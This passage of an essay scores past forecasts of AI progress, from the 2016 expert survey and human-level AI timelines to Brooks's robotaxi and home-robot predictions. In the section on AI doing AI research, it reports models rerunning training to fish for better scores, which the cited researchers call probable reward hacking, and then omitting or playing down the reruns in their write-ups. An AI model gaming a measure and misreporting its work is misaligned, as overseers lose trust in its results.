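It is less clear that AI has met the clause about generating the theorems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) makes clear that people chose the 4,000 problems, so a strict scorer could say that AI has met the milestone for proving theorems but not for thinking of them. Choosing a good question is part of a mathematician's work, and the 2016 researchers may have had it in mind when they gave such a late date. But proving the theorems looked like the most distant part in 2016, and AI did it more than thirty years before their date.

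### Games and physical tasks

On games and physical tasks, the researchers erred in the other direction, expecting AI to succeed sooner than it did. Angry Birds is the clearest case, because they thought it the easiest milestone. They forecast the StarCraft 2 and laundry-folding milestones for 2022, but Levermore and Alexander judged both unmet in early 2023.

The games are weaker evidence of a mistake than they appear. The researchers were forecasting what a leading laboratory could do within a year, and there is little sign that any leading laboratory wanted to master Angry Birds, so the lack of a successful program doesn't show that nobody could have built one. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to the forecast, having outranked 99.8% of human players by 2019.

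Lack of interest is a less likely explanation for the missed laundry forecast, because a machine that folded clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant would have obvious buyers. Two other physical milestones were not yet due when Levermore and Alexander scored the survey in early 2023. The combined forecasts gave robots an even chance of assembling any Lego set by 2024 and of beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres by 2028.

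Those verdicts show that some tasks took longer than predicted, but not that machines still can't do them. AI has changed too much since early 2023 for a "not met" verdict from then to describe what machines can do in 2026.

### The pattern of errors and the ten-year score

The table below groups the milestones by type to show the pattern. The forecasts are the combined dates from Grace and colleagues, and the outcomes outside mathematics come from Alexander.

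| Type | Task | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 |
| | Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 |
| | Write a school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| Images | Turn a short video into one from a new angle | 2028 | 2021 |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
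| | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | Not by early 2023 |
| | Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Physical | Fold laundry | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Mathematics | Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | By 2026 |
| | Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2026, on problems people supplied |

A few of these outcomes are debatable. For instance, the Python milestone was for a system given only a description of sorting and some examples, but the models that met it had seen a great deal of sorting code in training. Even so, language tasks came a few years earlier than predicted and mathematics decades earlier, while several games and the one physical task that was due came late.

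The researchers seem to have dated tasks largely by how hard people find them. Few people can do well in the Putnam, while almost anyone can fold a shirt, and the forecasts put the Putnam nearly thirty years later. For machines, the supply of examples mattered more. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text, including mathematics and program code, while robots had nothing comparable. Familiarity may have added to the error, since mathematics is closer to the researchers' own work than folding laundry is. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested in 2017 that the respondents put AI research last because they knew every difficulty of their own work but had only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involves.

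The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, so Levermore's calculation can now be roughly repeated on them. Thirteen milestones count as met: Levermore's ten, the school essay and the two in mathematics. Later progress may have met some of the other 19, but 12 of those don't affect the score. The researchers who named years had put these 12, which include translation, at about 50% by 2026, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. If the remaining seven all turned out the way the researchers thought more likely, the overall score is 0.20. If none of the 19 has been met, it is 0.33. Both figures include 0.05 from the two mathematics milestones. (A scorer who rejects the research milestone because people supplied the problems would subtract half of that.) The researchers who gave probabilities do no better, with 0.22 at best.

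Most of the gap between 0.20 and 0.33 comes from five milestones that the researchers thought 90% likely by 2026 and that machines had not reached in early 2023. These are Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, folding laundry, handling telephone banking as well as a human operator, and beating novices at half of the old Atari video games after 20 minutes of practice. If machines still fall short on any two of the five, the researchers' ten-year forecasts score worse than a forecast of 50% for every milestone.

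## How have the forecasts of human-level AI held up?

Nearly all the dates that experts gave for human-level AI are still in the future, so most of these forecasts can't be judged yet. The best available check is how experts have changed their dates as AI has improved. Machine-learning researchers barely changed their forecast between 2016 and 2022, then moved it 13 years earlier in 2023.

### The poll of 2012 and 2013

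To get figures for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013 when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 who replied (31%) came from four groups, and their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

| Group | Replies | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
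| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. People who attend AGI conferences mostly think researchers should be trying to build it, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The overall forecast of 2040 matches theirs, while the other groups' forecasts are eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as 2040 to 2050.

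The published dates also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Only seven people did so for the 50% question, but 28 did for the 90% question, so the median for that question would probably be later than 2075 if they were included. Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who thought the whole idea confused would not reply. They pressed 28 non-respondents by email and got three answers, too few to show whether this had happened.

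Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. Walsh surveyed a broader sample using the same definition, and Grace and colleagues report that the median dates were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace's team got similarly late dates with a much stricter definition, so the choice of respondents seems to have affected the date more than the definition did.

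Only the first of the poll's three dates, the 10% date of 2022, has passed. No machine met the definition by then, but this is very weak evidence against the forecasts, because the forecasters had thought it 90% likely that none would.

### Why "every task" and "every job" got different dates

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, or by 2061. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the figure was 122 years. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Yet the combined forecast for FAOL was 77 years later.

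The raw answers that AI Impacts published contain the same contradiction. Researchers who named years gave a median of 40 years for HLMI but 50 for "AI researcher", a single job. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

Nobody has fully explained the gap, but the most likely cause is what respondents had to think about first. Before the FAOL question, they estimated when four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract and easy to imagine machines doing.

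Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, mention two other possible explanations for the gap. The first is that respondents may not see jobs as bundles of tasks. The second is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction can't account for much of the gap unless the other respondents expected a disruption lasting most of a century.

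Forecasts also varied widely by where respondents had studied. Those with first degrees from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North American universities expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference, so the most eminent researchers had no distinct view that might deserve more trust.

The differences are too large to treat either 2061 or the FAOL date as a considered estimate. It is more useful to ask the same question repeatedly and see how the answer changes.

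### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(These are the dates in the paper on the 2023 survey, published in October 2025. Its FAOL date for 2016 is two years earlier than the original 122 years implies.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of researchers by a different team in late 2019, used a definition that required machines to do "every or almost every" human task, and also found an even chance by 2060. Among respondents who had answered in 2016, the combined date went from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small enough for this to be chance. There is no sign that progress between 2016 and 2019 led them to expect HLMI sooner.

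Then the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, between the 2022 survey and the next one in October 2023. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, along with the models that followed it. A change in who answered is a poor explanation, because the 2023 survey added researchers from four more publication venues, but their views were similar to those of researchers from the original two.

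The date given in 2023 was about 24 years away. Müller and Bostrom had remarked a decade earlier that forecasts of human-level AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when anyone asks. The 2016 and 2022 answers, at 45 and 37 years, didn't fit that pattern, but the 2023 answer does, so it may reflect habit as well as evidence.

The FAOL forecast moved even more, by 48 years, but remained about 70 years behind the HLMI forecast. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which is still slightly in the future. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025, and it did not arrive by then.

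### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute also questions superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a system that is on sale, costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. Panelists estimated the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened at all.

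According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of human-level AI at 80% and the year of its arrival at 2050. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put the chance of AGI at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a 62.5% chance on that assumption (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is midway between the two forecasts, so the experts gave AGI an even chance overall of arriving by roughly 2057.

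The panel's forecast looks surprisingly late, given that the 2023 survey's date for machines that could do everything, including physical work, was 2047, and AI had improved a great deal by spring 2026. But the panel is a different group of people, and its question was demanding in other ways. The answer would stay "no" if there were a single office job that AI could not do well, or if a panel could not agree.

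There are also signs that the panel was too cautious about the near future. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey opening and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

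The panel's next wave, in May and June, turned to harms from AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The May dates therefore predate the mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasted the panel's earlier forecasts with those of industry leaders, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The year 2026 is nearly over. These leaders know about unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also raise money based on what their products may become.

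### Dates from named people

Few researchers have been willing to publicly predict a date for human-level AI. For the book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent figures in AI when there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, and the average of their answers was 2099. Only Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford attach their names to their dates.

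In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) reported that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on much as before. The terms of the bet are stricter, with judges interviewing each candidate for two hours. The bet is still undecided, but as a forecast about conversation it looks much better than it did in 2018. Kurzweil also took passing the test to mean that a machine had reached human-level intelligence, which is much harder to defend now that machines converse so well but still fail at other work.

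In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2018 date passed without it, but his squared error was only 0.01 because he had given it a 10% chance. His well-known 2028 forecast can't count much for or against him either, because he gave it even odds. Legg deserves credit mainly for how early he thought human-level AI might come. Soon afterwards, half of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey answered 2050 or later.

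Brooks's forecast of even odds by 2200 fits his earlier "most likely, centuries" and cannot be judged yet. It allows some chance of an earlier arrival, so AGI in the 2030s would be strong evidence against his judgement but would not strictly refute it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll, telling them that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided" and that such talk ignored "the failure of all work in AI". He gave no date, and superintelligence did not arrive in the next few years, so his first remark has not been proved wrong, but his reason has aged badly. Within months of the poll's launch, deep networks had come to dominate the ImageNet contest, and the work he considered a failure led to the systems of 2026.

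The forecasts of the people who ticked "never" in the poll have not failed either.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI's ability to do the job of an AI researcher is a good measure of progress towards these dates. The 2016 respondents expected that job to take longer to automate than surgery, and automating it might speed up progress on everything else. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

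In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Over the preceding six months, however, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

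The company published new figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that AI agents completed without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

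Success rates varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the gains don't measure ability alone. Even so, the agents are clearly useful. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them.

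The people who set these tasks had already decided what needed doing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether a model could do a whole project, including coming up with the idea. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It judged the results against a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes.

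Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol got 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for that. Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

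Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reproducing the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but also found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

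One test with one target method is weak evidence, but Epoch got the same answer from a different kind of trial. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether the models could replace the staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that they could "not yet" do so.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of the pace of research across Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

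That estimate led forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of fast AI progress, to change within days their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it had to do without one or the other. In August, the group member with the earliest date had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

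The findings are compatible. Agents that complete half of their shorter assignments can make a laboratory much faster while people choose the assignments and check the results. It is harder to say how soon AI could take over the choosing and checking. Epoch's test suggests that this is a large remaining step, while the AI Futures forecasters expect faster research to get past it soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have also found progress increasingly difficult to measure.

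The 2016 respondents' forecasts have a mixed record so far. Their median estimate of the chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within ten years was zero, and by mid-2026 machines could not do the whole job. But those who named years gave a 50% chance by 2066, which would now look like a good central estimate only if progress slowed severely.

### Why people disagree about whether it has arrived

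If "human-level" means able to hold a conversation like a person, one can reasonably say that human-level AI arrived some time ago. It has not arrived under the 2016 definition of HLMI, which also requires machines to do every physical task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom's definition falls between these but is ambiguous. They later regretted not explaining whether "most human professions" meant most of the professions on a list or the ones in which most people work. The second reading gives far more weight to cooks, drivers and care workers.

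The definitions of human-level AI used to seem closer together because people expected machines to develop roughly as children do. In 2009, 21 people polled at a conference on AGI gave even odds that a machine would pass a nine-year-old's exams by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. On that schedule, a machine that could prove new theorems would already have mastered everything simpler. But AI proved publishable theorems in 2026 while still failing at three quarters of one kind of routine programming work at OpenAI.

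Because AI's abilities are so uneven, whether it counts as human-level depends on the definition. If the definition covers every skill, the weakest one determines the result, so falling short in a single occupation is enough to fail the Forecasting Research Institute's version. Most people judge AI by its strongest skills or by the ones they use. A mathematician and an engineer at the same company could both describe the same model accurately and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

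They may also disagree about how much human help to allow. A researcher who corrects an agent twice and gets a week's work from it in a day may consider it a capable colleague, while someone who has to check every claim in its report, as Epoch's staff did, may not trust it with a job. The definition of HLMI requires "unaided" machines, which favours the second view.

Part of the dispute is about future progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* notes that a growing number of AI researchers consider language models a dead end and want new designs. These researchers see today's failures as signs that current models lack something. The AI Futures forecasters expect the same failures to be fixed within a year or so, which makes it natural to say that human-level AI has almost arrived.

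If AI's abilities remain as uneven as they are now, the next forecasts to come due will be harder to score. Kurzweil could win his 2029 bet on the Turing test while the 2016 researchers' forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) remains unresolved.

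## Were roboticists right about robots and driverless cars?

Few of the dates forecast for human-level AI have passed, but many of those for robots and driverless cars have. Rodney Brooks published a long list of such forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded it in public every year since. He was right that robots able to help in ordinary homes would take a long time. He was probably far too cautious about driverless taxis, although he disputes this. The executives who promised self-driving cars by about 2020 were too optimistic.

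### Brooks's list and how he grades it

Brooks made his forecasts in response to hype. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) recalled that people feared truck-driving jobs were about to disappear and hoped that safe roads and a haven on Mars were about to arrive. His forecasts cover cars, robots, AI and space travel, and run until 1 January 2050.

Brooks dated his predictions in three ways: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Some have both an earliest and a latest date. In an early *Predictions Scorecard*, he explains that a "by 2018" forecast is right if the event happened by the end of 2018, and a "no earlier than 2019" forecast is right if it had not happened by then, which makes "no earlier than" forecasts easy to get right. In 2025 he added a "hemming and hawing" category for things that arrived early but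 not in the promised form.

Brooks based his dates on a rule of thumb. If nobody has shown a technology even in a laboratory, it is a very long way off, and if only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. Driverless cars had been prototypes for decades. In 1987 a German team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, but Brooks only began to see reports of cars on public roads with nobody inside in the last weeks of 2017. He also counted driverless cars as a success only if they became a viable business, so a demonstration was not enough.

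The table compares his grades with independent ones.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's grade | Independent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | No earlier than 2021 | Right | Borne out, narrowly |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Right | Borne out |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right (decided early) | Still open, very likely to hold |
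| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, in part of one city | No earlier than 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Mixed |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, product no earlier than 2030 | Right on the demonstration | Borne out on the demonstration, product still open |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right (decided early) | Still open, very likely to hold |
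| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Still open | Still open |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Borne out |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right | Mixed |

### Taxis in one, ten and fifty cities

Brooks expected the first driverless taxis to use marked stops, like buses, and to run only at certain times and in certain weather. (Some copies of his list give the date as 2022, but his later tables say 2021.) Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. At first, the service shut down at any hint of fog. General Motors suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another car had just hit.

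The forecast holds, but only if the suburbs of Phoenix don't count as a major city. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

Brooks's earliest date for robot taxis in ten US cities was a good estimate as well as a safe one. Waymo had three cities at the end of 2024 and five a year later. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) reported the tenth in early March 2026, fourteen months after Brooks's date. His forecast also required people to drive the same cars at other times, which hasn't happened and which Brooks now thinks is unlikely before 2050.

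Brooks predicted that robotaxis would not reach fifty cities by the end of 2027, and he declared himself right in mid-2026, about eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten during 2026 and thought it could not then reach fifty in 2027. His count was out of date, because Waymo was already in ten cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 in September. By late November, Waymo and Tesla had announced about 16 cities between them, and they would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. His prediction will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

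The list looked better in January 2024 than it does now. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics who felt vindicated after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets for causing traffic jams, obstructing emergency crews and sometimes injuring people. Brooks warned at the time that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent. Instead, Waymo grew to more than 4,000 vehicles and 500,000 rides a week by September 2026, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles in five cities. But safety incidents led the company to pull back from freeway driving in May 2026.

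### Is a taxi with remote help driverless?

Brooks's biggest apparent miss is his forecast that a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in even part of one city would come no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count it, mainly because people help the cars remotely.

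In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker, who views its camera feeds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the worker does not watch the car continuously and that the car can reject the advice. In February 2026 the company told Congress that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some staff can move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

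The cars depend on this help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Quartz (2026) reported that some Waymo cars sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. The advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

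Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff step in. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all refused to answer. Brooks reports a belief that staff step in every few miles, but Waymo's published figures make that look high. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, while its cars drove four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles for each hour of staff work. If the cars asked for help every four miles, each person would have to answer a request every 42 seconds. Staff could keep up only if most requests needed little more than a click.

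Remote help is a weak reason to discount the service. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that "self-driving" originally meant having neither a driver on board nor "a remote driver offering control inputs". Waymo's remote staff give advice but do not steer or brake, so its cars seem to meet that definition. Brooks has also agreed to count remotely assisted taxis towards his fifty-city forecast. That was generous, since it makes the forecast easier to disprove, but the table still has to classify the same kind of car consistently.

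Brooks has a better argument about where the cars stop. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house. His forecast said "arbitrary" locations and compared the service with an ordinary taxi. It also required a viable business. He puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but this doesn't show whether it makes a profit. The verdict is mixed because the forecast has failed if "arbitrary" means almost anywhere a passenger would reasonably ask, but is still open if it means exactly where a human driver would stop.

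### What the executives promised

Brooks's scorecards include a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by senior executives, which he collected in 2017. By his count, none of the 18 predictions with dates up to 2025 had come true by January 2026. Brooks is a strict judge of what counts as driverless, but some of the best-known promises from the period were broken under any definition. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. Two months earlier, Ford had promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals working in a ride-hailing service in 2021, but it had no such service that year.

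Ford's date was a better guide to the whole industry than Brooks's, though. It was about three years too early for a driverless taxi service like Waymo's in San Francisco, while Brooks's was about eight years too late. Brooks's error may be even larger, because 2032 was the earliest he thought such a service possible.

The promise of a self-driving family car has held up less well. In the 2010s people mostly imagined owning a car that would drive them anywhere. Tesla sells software called "Full Self-Driving", but Markey's office points out that it still requires constant human supervision. In November 2026 Tesla began offering the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, to selected customers. *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026) gives the price as $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription. Kothari notes in *The Tesla Cybercab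 Is Now Available In Dallas* that it is unclear how a privately owned Cybercab will meet federal safety standards.

Brooks was wrong about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its plan for taxis without steering wheels was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never happen. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin about eight months later, in September, and in Dallas in November. Tesla also runs taxis based on its ordinary Model Y in other cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules mean that drivers supervise them. The operation is still small. By September Tesla's fleet had driven about one million miles unsupervised, roughly 200 million fewer than Waymo's, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Tesla also relies more directly than Waymo on remote staff, who can take over a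 car and drive it at up to ten miles an hour.

### Robots for the home and for elderly people

Brooks's forecasts about household robots have held up much better. In 2018 he predicted that it would be at least 2026 before any laboratory demonstrated a robot that could cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps in almost any American home. In January 2026 he reported that nobody had demonstrated one. The best home robots, such as Amazon's Astro, navigated well but couldn't manage a single step.

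He reached this verdict partly by excluding small four-legged robots, which can climb stairs, because he considers them unsafe around children and useless for anything except scrambling about. That reason is questionable, since the 2018 forecast mentioned neither safety nor usefulness. But these robots also slip and can't open unfamiliar doors, so they still couldn't handle "just about any" home.

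Brooks predicted that a single robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would come no earlier than 2028. By mid-2026 he had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks, and declared himself right. The forecast doesn't come due until the end of 2027, but a deployed product by then would be very surprising. He also gave 2028 as the earliest date for a working product that carries parcels from a van into a house, and he has seen no plausible demonstration of that either.

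Many of these tasks depend on hands. Brooks forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he hoped they would be by 2040. Since 2018, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile. A suction cup bends to fit whatever it touches, so the robot has little to control once it has chosen where to grip. Hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly.

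Brooks has a stake in this subject. He co-founded iRobot, which has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots, and his current company makes warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some work. He also has decades of experience building robots that customers use, including thousands of humanoid upper bodies for factories.

He often calls himself too optimistic about robots, and says that his dates for an expensive home robot (2030) and an affordable one (2035) are "in real danger". This is odd, because slow progress can only make a "no earlier than" forecast more likely to be right. He seems to treat the dates as estimates of when the robots will arrive. If so, he expected household robots too soon and full taxi services too late.

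### Conversation and the "next big thing"

Brooks judges his forecast about conversation more harshly. In 2018, when the best socialbots could keep a chat going for about ten minutes, he predicted an agent that would carry long-term context and not easily fall into repetitive patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and systems in use in 2025. In 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT had avoided the repetitive patterns, but in January 2026 he concluded that he had been too optimistic about memory, because a language model keeps only the text in its context window.

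Brooks graded his 2018 forecast too harshly. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is a form of long-term context even though the underlying model does not change. Brooks now wants something closer to human memory of past events, and probably a model that keeps updating itself, but he required neither in his 2018 forecast.

Brooks judged himself more generously on his forecast that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He had said that someone would already be working on it and that papers about it already existed. He considers this forecast right. Large language models became the centre of attention in 2023, and the key paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in June 2017.

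The difficulty is the word "beyond", because language models are deep networks, and Brooks describes them as built on the same sort of network with many more layers. In 2018, a reader called Yann argued under the original post that the general idea of deep learning would not go away. Brooks replied that he had not meant that it would. He expected the hype around deep learning to burst and a new "poster child" to replace it, which applicants to the top graduate schools would mention more often.

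Under that explanation, language models fit the role of the new poster child well. As a forecast about technology, the prediction has not come true. Brooks still seems to have been looking for a different technology at the start of 2023, when he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The excitement about deep learning also did not collapse first, since language models increased it. The forecast's results are mixed, with a year left for something else to appear.

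Brooks's remark below the table of AI forecasts has aged worse. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". A single language model can now discuss history, write software and prove theorems. Brooks was much more accurate about machines that move.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

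In January 2026 Brooks listed a dozen reasons to doubt the companies building humanoid robots. The first, that their machines had not demonstrated any practical work, was too sweeping. Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, had been doing paid work since 2024, moving plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse. But a warehouse is much more predictable than a home, and Brooks pointed out that the companies' plans for customers' homes all relied on a person operating the robot remotely.

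Brooks objects mainly to how companies train humanoid robots. He argues that current methods ignore the forces and momentum of a real body and treat robots as "characters in video games". A robot that helps a person out of a bath has to feel the person's weight shift and respond at once. Brooks now predicts that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036. That would leave less than four years to fulfil his hope of dexterous hands by 2040.

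## Did automation remove the jobs it was expected to remove?

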